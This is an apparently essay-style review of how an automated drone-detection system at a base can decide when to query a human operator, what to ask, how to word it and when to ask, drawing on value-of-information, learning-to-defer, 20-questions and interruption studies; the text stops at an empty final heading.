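In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues make a similar objection to robots that ask for help whenever they can't confidently choose an action. If every available action leads to the same place, the robot may have low confidence in all of them, but no answer would improve the outcome.

### Robots, cameras and language models

Decision theorists developed the concept of value of information in the 1960s. *Decision-theoretic human-robot communication* (Kaupp and Makarenko, 2008) used it to decide when a robot should question its operator. The robot represented its beliefs about its surroundings as probabilities and treated the operator as a human sensor. It asked only when the expected benefit of the operator's observation exceeded the cost of obtaining it. *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion* (Kaupp, 2008) describes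 the result as a robot that adjusts its own autonomy, because it asks more when it is more uncertain about something that matters to its task.

In a user study with a navigation task, Kaupp and Makarenko found that their system beat ordinary remote driving on performance, operator workload and usability. This supports letting a robot drive itself and ask occasional questions. It doesn't show that selecting questions by their value of information leads to better questions than using a confidence threshold, because the study compared the system with a person who drove the whole time.

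Lore, Sweet and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Value of Information Estimators for Collaborative Human-Machine Information Gathering*, simulated an intruder wandering over an open area watched by six cameras. The system kept a map of the intruder's likely position, and at each step it could make one request to one camera. Either recognition software or a human analyst could then report whether the intruder was in view, with known error rates. Calculating the value of every possible request takes a lot of computing, so they trained a neural network to estimate it from an image of the map. Over 500 steps, the network's choices generally let the system locate the intruder more accurately and with less uncertainty than a hand-tuned planning method did.

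In a second simulation, a robot searched a building for another robot and could ask a simulated guard one of 16 true-or-false questions, such as whether the target was near the dining table. The network picked the most valuable question, as determined by an exhaustive calculation, 91% of the time. Most of its mistakes came just after the target changed rooms, when the network sometimes kept asking about the old room.

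Lore and colleagues defined an answer's value as the expected fall in entropy and left out the cost of asking because they knew of no standard way to set it. That approach is reasonable when the only aim is to find somebody, but in the drone example it would have the same fault as the confidence threshold. The operator's answer removes an expected 0.53 bits of entropy when the chance of a drone is 50% and only 0.12 bits when it is 5%, so the system would rank the worthless question at 50% above the useful one at 5%.

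In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) do account for the stakes. They studied language-model agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks for a user, often from incomplete instructions. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then generates candidate questions, predicts the possible answers to each, and estimates how much those answers would improve its final choice. It asks the question with the largest estimated improvement after subtracting a fixed cost, and stops asking when no improvement exceeds that cost.

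The tests covered flight recommendations, online shopping and a guessing game with two levels of stakes. Identifying an animal from 100 candidates earned 1 point, and diagnosing a patient from 15 possible diseases earned 10. Dong and colleagues compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model reached a set level of confidence. The table gives the scores for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the guessing game.

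| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The best alternative changed with the cost of a question, so a designer would have to find it by trial and error each time. The value-of-information method needed no tuning, and by Dong and colleagues' count it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their detailed results show a few other cases where it scored slightly below an alternative. With GPT-4.1 and a low question cost, for example, it scored 14.14, while a fixed allowance of up to 20 questions scored 14.40.

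The bottom row of the table matters more for surveillance. If the value of asking were calculated exactly, a system that asked only when it pred­icted a gain could not do worse on average than one that never asked. The model must have overestimated the value of the answers, and poor calibration is a likely reason. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and the diseases carried the larger reward.

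Two games show how the stakes changed the model's behaviour. When guessing an animal, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer, though its confidence was only 55%. A rule requiring 90% confidence would have reached the same answer at question 17. In the medical game, the 90% rule would have stopped at question nine with the wrong diagnosis. The model continued until question 13 because of the value of information, and by then its diagnosis had changed.

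### Learning when to defer

Engineers can instead train a model to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human's, an approach called learning to defer. The standard objective counts one error whenever the model answers and is wrong, or defers and the human is wrong, and training tries to minimise the total. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, give the best possible rule under this objective, which is to defer when the human's chance of being right about the case is greater than the probability the model assigns to the most likely type.

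The phrase "this particular case" points to the main advantage of a trained model. My example above gives the operator the same accuracy on every object, but a real operator may be excellent with gulls at dusk and poor with distant balloons. A trained model can learn such differences from data without anyone describing them.

The standard objective also treats all errors as equal, so it suits the base poorly. The system is 95% sure that track 43 is a bird, and the operator is right 90% of the time, so under this objective the system would keep its own answer and skip a question worth 0.355. At a 50% chance of a drone, it would defer to the operator's answer, which has an expected cost of 0.55, compared with 0.5 for raising the alert. Some versions of the method weight errors differently, and the base would need one of them.

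The model must also be trained on records of operators' answers, because it cannot learn where operators go wrong without examples of their mistakes. Each training example must include the sensor data, the object's true type and the operator's answer. Standard methods use an answer from every expert on every example, so a base with five operators and 10,000 recorded tracks would need 50,000 judgements. The log of past queries is a poor substitute because it covers only the tracks that the system selected for queries.

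Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) tried to reduce that burden in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*. Their model uses a small sample of a person's answers, as few as 20, to predict whether that person would be right about other images. Those predictions replace the missing records during training, and a similar sample lets the finished system adapt to a new person. Accuracy quickly approached that of a system trained on complete records. However, the ten experts were simulated, and each was always right about eight of the ten types of object and always wrong about the other two. That pattern is much easier to learn from 20 answers than a real operator's mistakes would be.

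Montreuil and colleagues show that adding experts can damage the classifier, because common training methods make the object types and the experts compete for the same score. With 32 simulated experts whose skills overlapped, a system trained with one widely used method was right on 71% of everyday photographs, compared with 91% for the classifier alone. Their method, which estimates the type probabilities and each expert's accuracy separately, reached 92%. In a test with real people's answers, it raised accuracy from 89% to 96%, but most of the older methods did almost as well.

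Operators also change shifts and get tired, and some deferral methods now allow for fatigue. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows both the available experts and their accuracy to change while the system is running. The system receives feedback only on whether the answer it chose was right. Under certain assumptions, the upper limit on its average shortfall against the best fixed strategy halves each time the number of decisions grows eightfold.

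That design would be hard to use at a base. To find out who is reliable, the system must sometimes choose at random, either naming a type or picking an expert. In a test on news articles, it made half of its first 400 decisions this way, and one in ten by the 10,000th. It also has to learn whether each chosen answer was correct, but people at the base might never find out what an object was after it has left.

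Neither these three learning-to-defer studies nor the value-of-information studies used defence data. The learning-to-defer studies tested their methods on everyday photographs, pictures of clothing and traffic signs, forest records, news articles and artificial data, mostly with simulated experts. In the value-of-information studies, Lore and colleagues simulated an intruder, and Cohn and colleagues, whose work had some US Army funding, used small artificial problems.

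### Setting the costs

The figures of 10 and 1 are hard to justify. One way to set them is to ask the commander how likely a drone would have to be before the guards should go and look. An answer of "1 in 11" implies that missing a drone is 10 times as bad as a false alert, and "1 in 101" implies that it is 100 times as bad. People may find this question easier than comparing the two errors directly, but their answers could still vary with the wording or with how recently somebody missed a drone.

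The choice strongly affects which questions the system asks. For an object with a 20% chance of being a drone, the value of an answer changes as follows.

| Cost of a missed drone (a false alert costs 1) | Value of the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0 |

A more dangerous drone doesn't always justify more questions. When a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alert, the system should send the guards whatever the operator says. In Dong and colleagues' games, higher stakes led to more questions because every wrong diagnosis lost the same reward. Making both errors 10 times as bad would also justify more questions at the base, since every answer would be worth 10 times as much. Making only misses worse shifts the range where asking is worthwhile towards cases in which a drone is less likely.

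A mistaken estimate of the operator's accuracy can be worse than a poorly chosen cost. Suppose an object has a 45% chance of being a drone, and the system assumes the operator is right 90% of the time when the true figure is 70%. The system would calculate a small gain from asking, so it would ask, and it would stand down whenever the operator said "bird". The expected cost would rise from 0.55 to about 1.5. This is a good reason to estimate the operator's error rates during the mission, as Muesing's design does.

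The operator may also not have the information, and *Estimating Information Value in Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning Systems* accounts for that possibility. If there is a 60% chance that the operator can make out track 43, and the operator will otherwise answer "I can't tell", the value of asking falls from 0.355 to 0.213, while the cost of the interruption stays the same.

The cost of asking is the hardest number to set. *Estimating Information Value* divides it into the cost of communicating and the harm to the person's current task. That harm depends on the moment, since a question that is harmless on a quiet night could make the operator lose a track on a busy one. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, which they call a simplification, because measuring mental effort is still an open problem.

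*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) uses a cost that is high immediately after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its entropy, as a share of the maximum possible, exceeds the current cost. This is a sensible way to discourage several questions in a row, but it doesn't account for the stakes. If the minimum were 0.3, a robot using this rule would never ask about track 43, whose entropy is 29% of the maximum.

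A base could limit the number of questions instead of estimating the burden of each interruption. If the operator can reasonably answer ten an hour, engineers can use past traffic to find the threshold that the value of an answer exceeds for about ten tracks an hour. The system would then ask only about tracks above that threshold. Lore and colleagues used a cruder limit in their building search, where the robot could ask only once every five steps. Somebody must still decide how many questions are reasonable, but a commander can observe that more easily than work out how many false alerts are as bad as one interruption.

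### Looking beyond one question

The calculation so far assumes that the system asks one question and then acts, which can make it stay silent when it should ask. If the chance of a drone is 50%, one answer of "bird" lowers it to 10%, which is still high enough for an alert. But if a second operator, judging independently, also says "bird", the chance falls to 1.2% and the system can safely stand down. Asking the first operator, and the second only if the first says "bird", cuts the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.145. A system that looks only one question ahead would ask neither operator, because the first answer alone would not change its decision to alert.

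The computation grows quickly as a system plans more questions ahead. The 16 questions in Lore and colleagues' building search can form 256 sequences of two and 4,096 of three, before counting the different answers. Most systems therefore choose one question at a time and repeat the calculation after each answer.

Cohn and colleagues proved that this shortcut is optimal if the robot can ask only one question, must ask it immediately, and never revises its plan afterwards. They then tested how much the shortcut loses when those conditions are relaxed, using two small simulated worlds, a branching path and a three-by-three grid. When the robot could ask two questions, choosing them one at a time did better than the best fixed pair in two of four tests and was within 7% of it in the others. Unlike the fixed pair, this method let the robot choose the second question after hearing the first answer.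 Cohn and colleagues did not test the best possible strategy, which would also adapt to the first answer but plan for it in advance, because computing it was not feasible.

The shortcut can also make a system ask too readily. In one test, it valued an answer at 0.021, but the answer was worth only 0.016 when the robot later received one other piece of information without asking, and 0.012 when it received two. A robot relying on the first figure might therefore value the answer at nearly twice its worth and ask when it shouldn't. Postponing the question until the answer could affect the next move raised the average gain from 0.715 to 0.869 in one version of the grid but made no difference in another. At the base, each new camera frame also provides information without a query, so a system that ignores future frames will tend to overvalue the operator's answer while the object is far away.

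## What should the system ask, and in what words?

Once the system decides to query the operator, it has to choose a question. "Is it a drone?" and "What is it?" can refer to the same blurred picture, but they allow different answers, and some answers are easier to turn into a probability. Wording also matters, because mentioning the system's own guess may influence the reply.

### Yes or no, or a choice of types

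Suppose a new object, track 44, has a 40% chance of being a drone, a 40% chance of being a bird, and a 10% chance each of being a balloon or a light aircraft. These probabilities have an entropy of 1.72 bits. The table compares four questions, assuming the operator answers each correctly 90% of the time and that wrong answers to the last question are spread evenly across the incorrect types. The last column uses the earlier penalties of 10 units for missing a drone and 1 for alerting the guards needlessly.

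| Question about track 44 | Entropy removed (bits) | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a light aircraft? | 0.21 | 0 |
| Is it a drone? | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Does it have a motor? | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Is it a drone, bird, balloon or light aircraft? | 1.17 | 0.23 |

The light-aircraft question will probably get a "no", and neither answer would change the decision to alert the guards. The motor question divides the probability exactly in half, so it removes slightly more entropy than "Is it a drone?" But it is worth less than half as much, because a "yes" would not distinguish drones from light aircraft, and the guards only need to hear about drones.

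The choice among four types does best on both measures, although the assumption of equal accuracy favours it, because a person choosing among four types has more ways to be wrong. If accuracy on that question fell to 80%, the answer would still remove 0.82 bits, but its value would drop to 0.07, about half that of "Is it a drone?"

Answers to a multiple-choice question also take more data to interpret. For a yes-or-no question about drones, the system can use just two rates, how often the operator says "yes" when the object is a drone and how often when it is something else. With four types of object and four possible answers, it needs twelve rates. A base with few confirmed tracks may not be able to estimate them all.

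Exclusions are useful when the operator can rule out a type but can't name the right one. An operator who notices that the object never flaps or glides may be fairly sure that it isn't a bird without knowing whether it is a drone or a balloon. If such judgements are right 90% of the time, "not a bird" raises the chance that track 44 is a drone from 40% to 62%. "Not a light aircraft" raises it only to 44%, because a light aircraft was already unlikely. Muesing's design accepts exclusions for this reason, and they are easy to add to a display.

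### Open questions

People who need to identify something mostly ask open questions. *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (Gervits, Briggs and colleagues, 2021) analysed typed conversations between an experimenter, acting as a remote "commander", and 22 people who each steered a virtual robot around a spacecraft. The participants had to put away unfamiliar tools with invented names, such as "temporal emitter", and could ask the commander questions. Half of the participants' messages were open questions beginning with words like "what" or "where", 15% were yes-or-no questions, 3% offered a list of options, and the rest were statements.

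The participants needed only 1.7 questions on average to resolve an ambiguity. Gervits and colleagues had expected about three, because each kind of tool varied in three features. But the participants didn't always choose their questions efficiently. They asked about colour most often, even though only half of the kinds of tool varied in colour. The researchers then built a program that uses entropy to choose its questions, which outperformed a simpler program that fills in a list of missing details.

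The commander in this experiment knew the right answers and gave them in a standard form, but an operator at the base may be wrong and may phrase an answer in many ways. *Probabilistic Semantic Data Association for Collaborative Human-Robot Sensing* (Wakayama and Ahmed, 2021) describes what can go wrong when a scientist tells a robot on another planet, "I see a good calcite specimen near the center of the crater." Speech software might transcribe "calcite" as "cow sight" and "crater" as "creator". It might fail to identify which words name the rock and which name the place, or to recognize that "near" and "close to" mean the same thing. The scientist may also have been looking at a different rock.

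Templates largely solve the first three problems. If the operator builds a sentence from menus, such as "The target is / near / the pond", the software doesn't have to recognize speech or match synonyms. But a clear answer can still be about the wrong object.

This kind of mistake can badly distort the system's estimates. Suppose track 41 has a 48% chance of being a drone, and an operator who is right 90% of the time says "bird". Bayes' rule lowers the chance to 9%. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the operator was looking at another nearby object, and four in five such objects are birds, the correct figure is about 20%. Wakayama and Ahmed's method estimates the chance of such a mix-up for each report, using the system's current probabilities for the objects. In their simulated search for rocks, the estimates held up well when reports were wrong or ambiguous. At the base, drawing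 a box around the object in question would also help prevent mix-ups.

Language models can now convert most free-text replies into a template, and those that Dong and colleagues tested also composed their own questions. This makes open questions more practical than they were in 2021, but a model cannot detect from the words alone that the operator looked at the wrong object. The system also needs many past answers to a question to estimate how often operators get it right. Even if they answer "Drone or bird?" correctly 90% of the time, a newly composed wording might have a different error rate. It therefore seems sensible to use language models to interpret operators' unprompted remarks, and to keep the wording of routine queries fixed.

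### The game of 20 questions

A system that can ask several questions in a row needs a rule for choosing the next one. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (Tsiligkaridis, Sadler and Hero, 2013) treats this problem as a game of 20 questions in which some answers are wrong. The researchers wanted to find out what a person adds to an automated target-recognition sensor, and the US Army Research Office supported their work.

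In the game, a target is somewhere on a map, and every question has the form "Is it in this region?" The system begins with a probability for each part of the map. It picks a region that contains exactly half of the total probability, asks about it, updates the map by Bayes' rule, and repeats the process. If each answer has a probability ε of being wrong, whichever way the truth lies, halving is the best possible rule for reducing entropy. Each answer then removes, on average,

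1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) bits.

An answer with a 10% error rate gives 0.53 bits of information, while one with a 40% error rate gives only 0.03. One answer from a person who is right 90% of the time is therefore worth about 18 answers from a sensor that is right 60% of the time.

For example, suppose the target is equally likely to be in any of 16 squares. The system asks whether it is in the eight northern squares, and an operator with a 10% error rate says "yes". The northern squares now hold 90% of the probability and the southern squares 10%. The next region the system asks about must again hold half the probability, so it could consist of four northern squares and four southern ones. The system keeps asking about squares it has nearly ruled out because the first answer may have been wrong.

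The system can also question a sensor and an operator at the same time if it asks them about different but overlapping regions. Suppose the target is somewhere along a one-kilometre fence. The system could ask the sensor about the stretch from 125 to 625 metres and the operator about 375 to 875. The four possible pairs of answers each correspond to 250 metres of fence. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues proved that, on average, this works as well as waiting for the sensor's answer and then choosing the best question for the operator. So the system doesn't need to delay the operator's question, provided that the two make mistakes independently and their error rates are known. If the error rates are unknown, halving is no longer the best rule.

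In the model, the sensor's error rate stays constant, but a person makes more errors as the questions become finer. In one simulation, the sensor was wrong 40% of the time. The simulated person was wrong about 17% of the time when the current estimate was off by a tenth of the width of the search area, and about 29% when it was off by a thousandth. The person and the sensor together located the target more accurately than the sensor alone and, over a wide range of questions, more accurately than two sensors. The person helped most in the first few questions, and more when the sensor was worse. After enough questions, a second sensor would help more than the person.

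This suggests asking the operator coarse questions early and leaving fine measurements to the sensors. But no people took part in the simulations, and the result follows largely from the assumption that people struggle with fine distinctions. Tsiligkaridis and colleagues also considered only the target's location and left classification to future work. By analogy, an operator should be better at telling drones from birds than at telling one model of drone from another. The halving rule is less suited to classification, because it takes no account of the decision. For track 44, following it would mean asking the motor question instead of the more valuable "Is it a drone?"

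### Choosing a question and a move together

A robot searching for a target has to decide where to go and what to ask, and the two decisions affect each other. Learning that the target is in the kitchen is more useful to a robot that can get there before the target leaves. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have worked on this problem for several years.

*Closed-loop Bayesian Semantic Data Fusion for Collaborative Human-Autonomy Target Search* (Burks, Loefgren and colleagues, 2018) describes a game of cops and robbers played by small wheeled robots in a mock-up of a home. The robber wandered from room to room at random while the cop, which had a camera, tried to catch it. A person watched the security cameras. The cop could ask this person yes-or-no questions such as "Is the robber in the kitchen?", and the person could also volunteer statements built from menus.

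The cop's plan came from a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when the true situation is hidden. It assigns each action a long-term value based on where the robber might be and what the cop might learn. Each action combined a move with a question, such as "go east and ask whether the robber is in front of the fern". An answer's value therefore depends on how much it helps to catch the robber rather than how much entropy it removes.

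Five moves and 50 questions make 250 possible combinations, which was too many to plan for at once. Burks and colleagues therefore split the problem into two levels. The upper level chose a room to search and a room to ask about, and the lower level chose the moves and questions within a room, where there were only 20 or 40 combinations. The computer took a few hours to work out the room plans in advance, but the robot could then consult them in a fraction of a second.

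The software ranked the questions by their estimated value and showed the person the best few at once. The ranking is only approximate below the top question, because the planning method discards many actions that are never the best choice. Still, a short list lets people skip questions they can't answer.

*Collaborative human-autonomy semantic sensing through structured POMDP planning* (Burks, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) reports how many seconds the cop took to catch the robber in each run.

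| Robber's starting room | Robot alone | Remarks only | Answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map, library | 307 | 80 | 51 | 69 |
| First map, study | 191 | 132 | 42 | 61 |
| First map, kitchen | 123 | 87 | 75 | 40 |
| Second map, billiard room | 176 | 86 | 87 | 46 |
| Second map, study | 214 | 183 | 99 | 35 |
| Average | 202 | 114 | 71 | 50 |

Human help shortened every search, and answering questions worked better than volunteering remarks in four of the five cases. But the table covers one participant, with one run per combination, and the robber moved at random, so some of the differences could easily be luck.

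In the HARPS experiment, by contrast, volunteering remarks worked somewhat better than answering questions. This may be partly because participants answered only 57% of the drone's questions on average, and some said it was hard to notice when one had appeared.

The home experiment also shows how often people report where someone is not. On the first map, 60% of the person's statements about rooms were negative, such as "The robber is not in the kitchen." A camera that shows an empty room can support only a negative statement. Of the statements that mentioned a piece of furniture, 78% were positive, presumably because the robber was in view.

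In one run, the person made a series of mistaken statements that moved the cop's estimate to the wrong place, and later statements corrected it. The software could recover because it treated every statement as possibly wrong and never reduced the probability of the other rooms to zero.

The drone kept returning to a town in the corner of the map, so one HARPS participant lied about the target's location to make it leave. Burks and colleagues point out that truthfully saying the target was not in the town would have worked equally well. If a display only accepts information, people who want to give an order may disguise it as information. A surveillance system should therefore have a separate control for instructions such as "look somewhere else".

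### Places and sketches

The answer to a location question is less definite than it sounds. An operator who says that an object is north of the road is probably right if it is 100 metres north, but could easily be mistaken if it is 5 metres north. The Colorado systems represent this with a softmax function, which makes the chance of each answer change gradually with position. For a yes-or-no question about a straight road, a simple version is

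chance of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−y/10)),

where y is the object's distance north of the road in metres. The chance is 50% on the road itself, 73% at 10 metres north and 95% at 30 metres north. When the operator says "yes", the system multiplies the probability of each possible position by the chance of a "yes" from there.

At the base, the radar already locates track 41 to within about 15 metres, so a question about the road would add almost nothing. Location questions become useful when the sensors lose an object, for instance behind a line of trees.

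They also need landmarks that the system and the operator both know. HARPS lets people add landmarks by drawing around an area on a map and naming it. In one example, the software reduced a hand-drawn outline of 661 points to a shape with four corners. It then divided the map into five areas: near the shape, and north, south, east and west of it. The drone could now ask questions such as "Is the target north of the pond?"

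Each sketch adds five possible questions, and the software must consider every combination of question and move. In simulations with artificial users, about one sketch a minute worked best. The human participants showed no clear optimum, but three of the four runs with the most sketches failed. The drone planned poorly in those runs and repeated its routes. An operator who adds more detail can therefore make the system worse at choosing its next move.

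A sketch can also be the answer itself. In a simulation in *Bayesian Online Learning for Human-assisted Target Localization* (Seo and Kia, 2023), three drones with cameras tracked a target across an area 10 metres square while two operators circled it on a screen with a stylus. The operators provided only about ten observations, while the drones took a measurement at most time steps. The table gives the typical position error over 100 runs.

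| Condition | Drones alone | With operators |
|---|---|---|
| Each drone detects the target 80% of the time | 0.390 m | 0.375 m |
| Each drone detects the target 60% of the time | 0.427 m | 0.410 m |
| Three detection failures lasting 2 to 4 seconds | 0.517 m | 0.438 m |
| Seven detection failures lasting 2 to 4 seconds | 0.647 m | 0.480 m |

The circles reduced the error by 4% when the drones usually saw the target, but by 26% when they lost it seven times. This fits the 20-questions model's conclusion that a person helps more when the sensor is worse.

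Seo and Kia also had the software learn how reliable each operator was. The software divides the area into 400 points and treats a circle around 20 of them as 20 separate claims, only one of which can be right. As a result, the operator who drew large circles got a lower reliability score than the one who drew small circles, even though the large circles were correct. The score combines accuracy with precision. An honest operator who draws a wide circle because the picture is blurred would look unreliable, so a system that uses such scores shouldn't apply them to other kinds of answers.

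### Should the operator see the system's guess?

Roboticists have tested adding the context, the robot's own guess, how uncertain it is, and feedback about the sensors it used to a robot's requests for help. People helped a toy robot recognise the shapes of blocks in one experiment and helped a mobile robot work out where it was in another, while the researchers secretly controlled the robots' behaviour. In both tasks, the same combination led to the most accurate answers, including more accurate answers than the combination that specialists in human-robot interaction had expected to be best. The participants were not the robots' supervisors and might not have understood the robots' situation, so an operator who has been watching a console for hours may need less explanation.

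The system's guess is the most contentious addition to a query. Showing it can save time, since the operator only has to check one suggestion. It also shows the operator any mistake the system has made, which may prompt a useful correction. But the operator may simply repeat the guess, and the system would then count its own guess as new evidence.

For example, the system is 95% sure that track 43 is a bird, and an operator judging independently is right 90% of the time. Suppose the display shows the guess "bird", and the operator sometimes repeats it without making a judgement.

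| How often the operator repeats "bird" | Operator's accuracy | Drones the operator calls birds | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 10% | 0.355 |
| 30% of the time | 91.5% | 37% | 0.249 |
| 50% of the time | 92.5% | 55% | 0.178 |
| Always | 95% | 100% | 0 |

Most of these objects are birds, so an operator who repeats the system's guess is usually right but gives the system no new information. Showing the guess therefore makes the operator's answers more accurate but less useful. An experiment that measured only the accuracy of the answers could conclude that showing the guess was a good idea. To test whether it helps, researchers would need to measure the accuracy of the final estimate, after the system has combined the answer with its own evidence.

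In this example, an answer that contradicts the system's guess keeps its full weight, because an operator who says "drone" when the display says "bird" can't be repeating the guess. If a display must show the guess, the system could therefore give agreement less weight than disagreement, but this would first require an estimate of how often operators repeat the guess they are shown.

It is less clear whether people copy a machine in this way, though they do copy other people. In Solomon Asch's experiments, participants went along with a group's plainly wrong answer 37% of the time. Bard, in a radio report for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes an experiment in which children and adults answered very easy questions in the company of small humanoid robots that sometimes suggested a wrong answer. The robots did not sway the adults, but 74% of the children's wrong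 answers matched the robots' suggestions.

Questions can also mislead people by mentioning things that were never there.

*Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which human interviewers asked witnesses misleading questions about objects that had not been in a scene. The witnesses' recall was 40% less accurate than that of people who had not received the false information. The same questions had no such effect when a small humanoid robot asked them from the same script.

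These results offer some reassurance that adults don't automatically accept what a machine suggests. However, the adults in Bard's study were answering questions with obvious answers, and the witnesses were remembering a scene they had seen. An operator looking at a few dark pixels has much less evidence to weigh against a display reading "bird, 95%". The operator may also have good reason to defer to software that is usually right, unlike the robot, which gave silly answers.

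The cops-and-robbers display showed the person a map of the cop's estimate of the robber's location. The software then combined the person's answers with the cop's own detections as if the map had not influenced those answers. That was probably harmless when the robber was in plain view of a camera, but the researchers did not test a version without the map, so its effect is unknown.

A reasonable compromise is to ask first and show the guess afterwards. The system can then treat the first answer as evidence that is at least independent of the guess, and the operator can still point out a mistake once the guess appears. If the operator changes the answer, the system should record both versions but not count them as separate observations. This order loses any time the guess would have saved, so it suits track 43 better than an object that is seconds from the fence. Another reason to be careful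 about displaying confidence is that it can change how much operators trust the system in general.

### Rewriting a query

A poor query about track 43 might show a camera picture containing several small objects, with this text underneath:

> Track 43: BIRD (95%). Confirm? Yes / No

A better version would draw a box around one object, label it "43", and ask:

> What is the object in the box? Drone / Bird / Something else / Can't tell

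If the operator chose "Can't tell", the system would ask whether they could rule out any of the types. After the operator answered, it would show its own guess and offer a space for remarks.

The box reduces the risk that the operator will judge the wrong object. As the track 41 example showed, a one-in-five chance of such a mix-up can more than double the probability that the track is a drone even though the operator answered "bird".

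The system should not ask "Confirm?" because an operator could read it as a request for approval, such as permission to stop watching the object. It should instead ask "What is the object in the box?", which can only be read as a question about the object.

Removing the system's guess, "BIRD (95%)", from the query keeps the operator's answer independent of it. The experiments with robots don't prove that operators would copy the guess, but if they copied it half the time, the query would lose half its value. Showing the guess after the operator answers keeps most of the benefit of showing it.

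The "something else" option covers objects such as kites and balloons, which an operator would otherwise have to call a drone or a bird. The guards need to know only whether the object is a drone, so a longer list of types would add little here and would require estimating more error rates.

The earlier figure of 0.213 units, for an operator who can't make out the object 40% of the time, depends on offering "Can't tell" as an answer. Without it, the operator would have to guess in those cases, overall accuracy would fall to 74%, and the value would drop to 0.123. The follow-up question about exclusions recovers some information from operators who can't name the type, and it takes no time when they can.

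The space for remarks is there because, in both Colorado experiments, searches went best on average when people could volunteer information as well as answer questions.

The evidence for these changes comes mostly from calculations and from experiments on other tasks. Specialists failed to predict the best wording for a robot's questions, so the base should try both versions on its own operators. It should use recorded tracks whose types are known and compare the system's final estimates.

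## When should the question be put, and what if no answer comes?

A well-worded query is useless if the answer comes after the object has arrived. The system has to decide when to ask and what to do if nobody replies.

### Asking now or waiting

Suppose track 45 will reach the perimeter in 60 seconds, and the system must decide before then whether to alert the guards. The operator takes 20 seconds on average to turn to a new query, then needs 15 seconds to study a picture and answer. The system can therefore wait at most about 25 seconds before asking.

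Until then, the system can wait for more sensor data, which may resolve the uncertainty without interrupting the operator. If the next radar pass comes in 10 seconds, the system can check the result and still have 15 seconds to ask. If the pass comes in 40 seconds, the system must either ask before it has the result or proceed without the operator's help.

A query can go unanswered in time even when the average wait for the operator's attention fits within the time left. If the operator is equally likely to become free at any moment, the chance of getting the operator's attention within x seconds is 1 − e^(−x/20). A query sent now has 45 seconds to get attention and an 89% chance of a timely answer. Waiting 25 seconds to send it leaves 20 seconds and lowers the chance to 63%.

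The table compares three plans. Like track 43, track 45 has a 5% chance of being a drone, so a timely answer is worth 0.355 units if no other information arrives. The example assumes that an interruption carries a penalty of 0.1 units, and that the radar pass has a 60% chance of identifying the object for certain and otherwise shows nothing new.

| Plan | Expected cost, radar pass at 10 seconds | Expected cost, radar pass at 40 seconds |
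|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Ask now | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Wait for the radar, then ask if still unsure | 0.123 | 0.209 |

With the early pass, the system should wait, because it usually won't have to ask. With the late pass, the system should ask now. Waiting for the late pass and then asking is slightly worse than never asking, because the operator would have only 5 seconds to notice the query.

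The 25-second limit is also too long in the second case. Since the radar will probably identify the object anyway, a query is worth sending only if the chance of a timely answer is above 70%. The system would have to send it within about 20 seconds, or sooner if other queries were already waiting.

*Estimating Information Value in Collaborative Multi-Agent Planning Systems* applies similar reasoning to software that helps military units reschedule their tasks. The software receives a task's outcome when the task ends, so asking a person beforehand is worth only as much as the early answer improves the schedule. The software also looks for times when the person is likely to know the answer. A unit's leader, for instance, can judge a task's chances better just before it starts than long in advance. Likewise, an operator may recognise a drone at 600 metres that was a few dark pixels at 1,800,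 so waiting can improve the operator's answer as well as the sensor data.

### What an interruption does to the operator

A query takes the operator away from other tracks, which keep moving. Loft, Sadler and colleagues (2015) studied interruptions in a simulated submarine track-management task in *The Chronic Detrimental Impact of Interruptions*. They explain that the harm in such work can last well beyond the first action after an interruption, because the operator has to recover an understanding of several unfolding events.

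*Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* reports that, in a simulation, interruptions such as answering a telephone significantly reduced controllers' awareness of the situation. But telephone calls helped the watchers in Mackworth's experiments, perhaps because they had too little to do, whereas the controllers were already busy.

Operators can also give a question too much attention. Cummings used an instant-messaging window to question people supervising missiles in a US Navy simulation. The messages were meant to measure awareness and workload unobtrusively, but some participants fixated on them and neglected the missiles, and mission performance fell.

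Some of the evidence on interrupting people at easy or difficult moments comes from medicine. In *An experimental study on the impact of clinical interruptions*, 26 trainee doctors practised inserting a catheter into a large vein. The researchers interrupted 15 of them while they were using ultrasound to reach the vein and the other 11 while they were cleaning the skin. The first group took a median of 148 seconds and two attempts to reach the vein, and the second took 44 seconds and one attempt. The time spent on the interruption may account for some of the delay, but not for the extra attempts.

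Frequent interruptions may slow people down even between interruptions. *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance* found that people who were interrupted more often became faster and made fewer errors in the order of steps when they were interrupted, but were slower on uninterrupted tasks. An operator who expects a query at any moment might therefore work more slowly throughout a shift.

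### Four ways to interrupt

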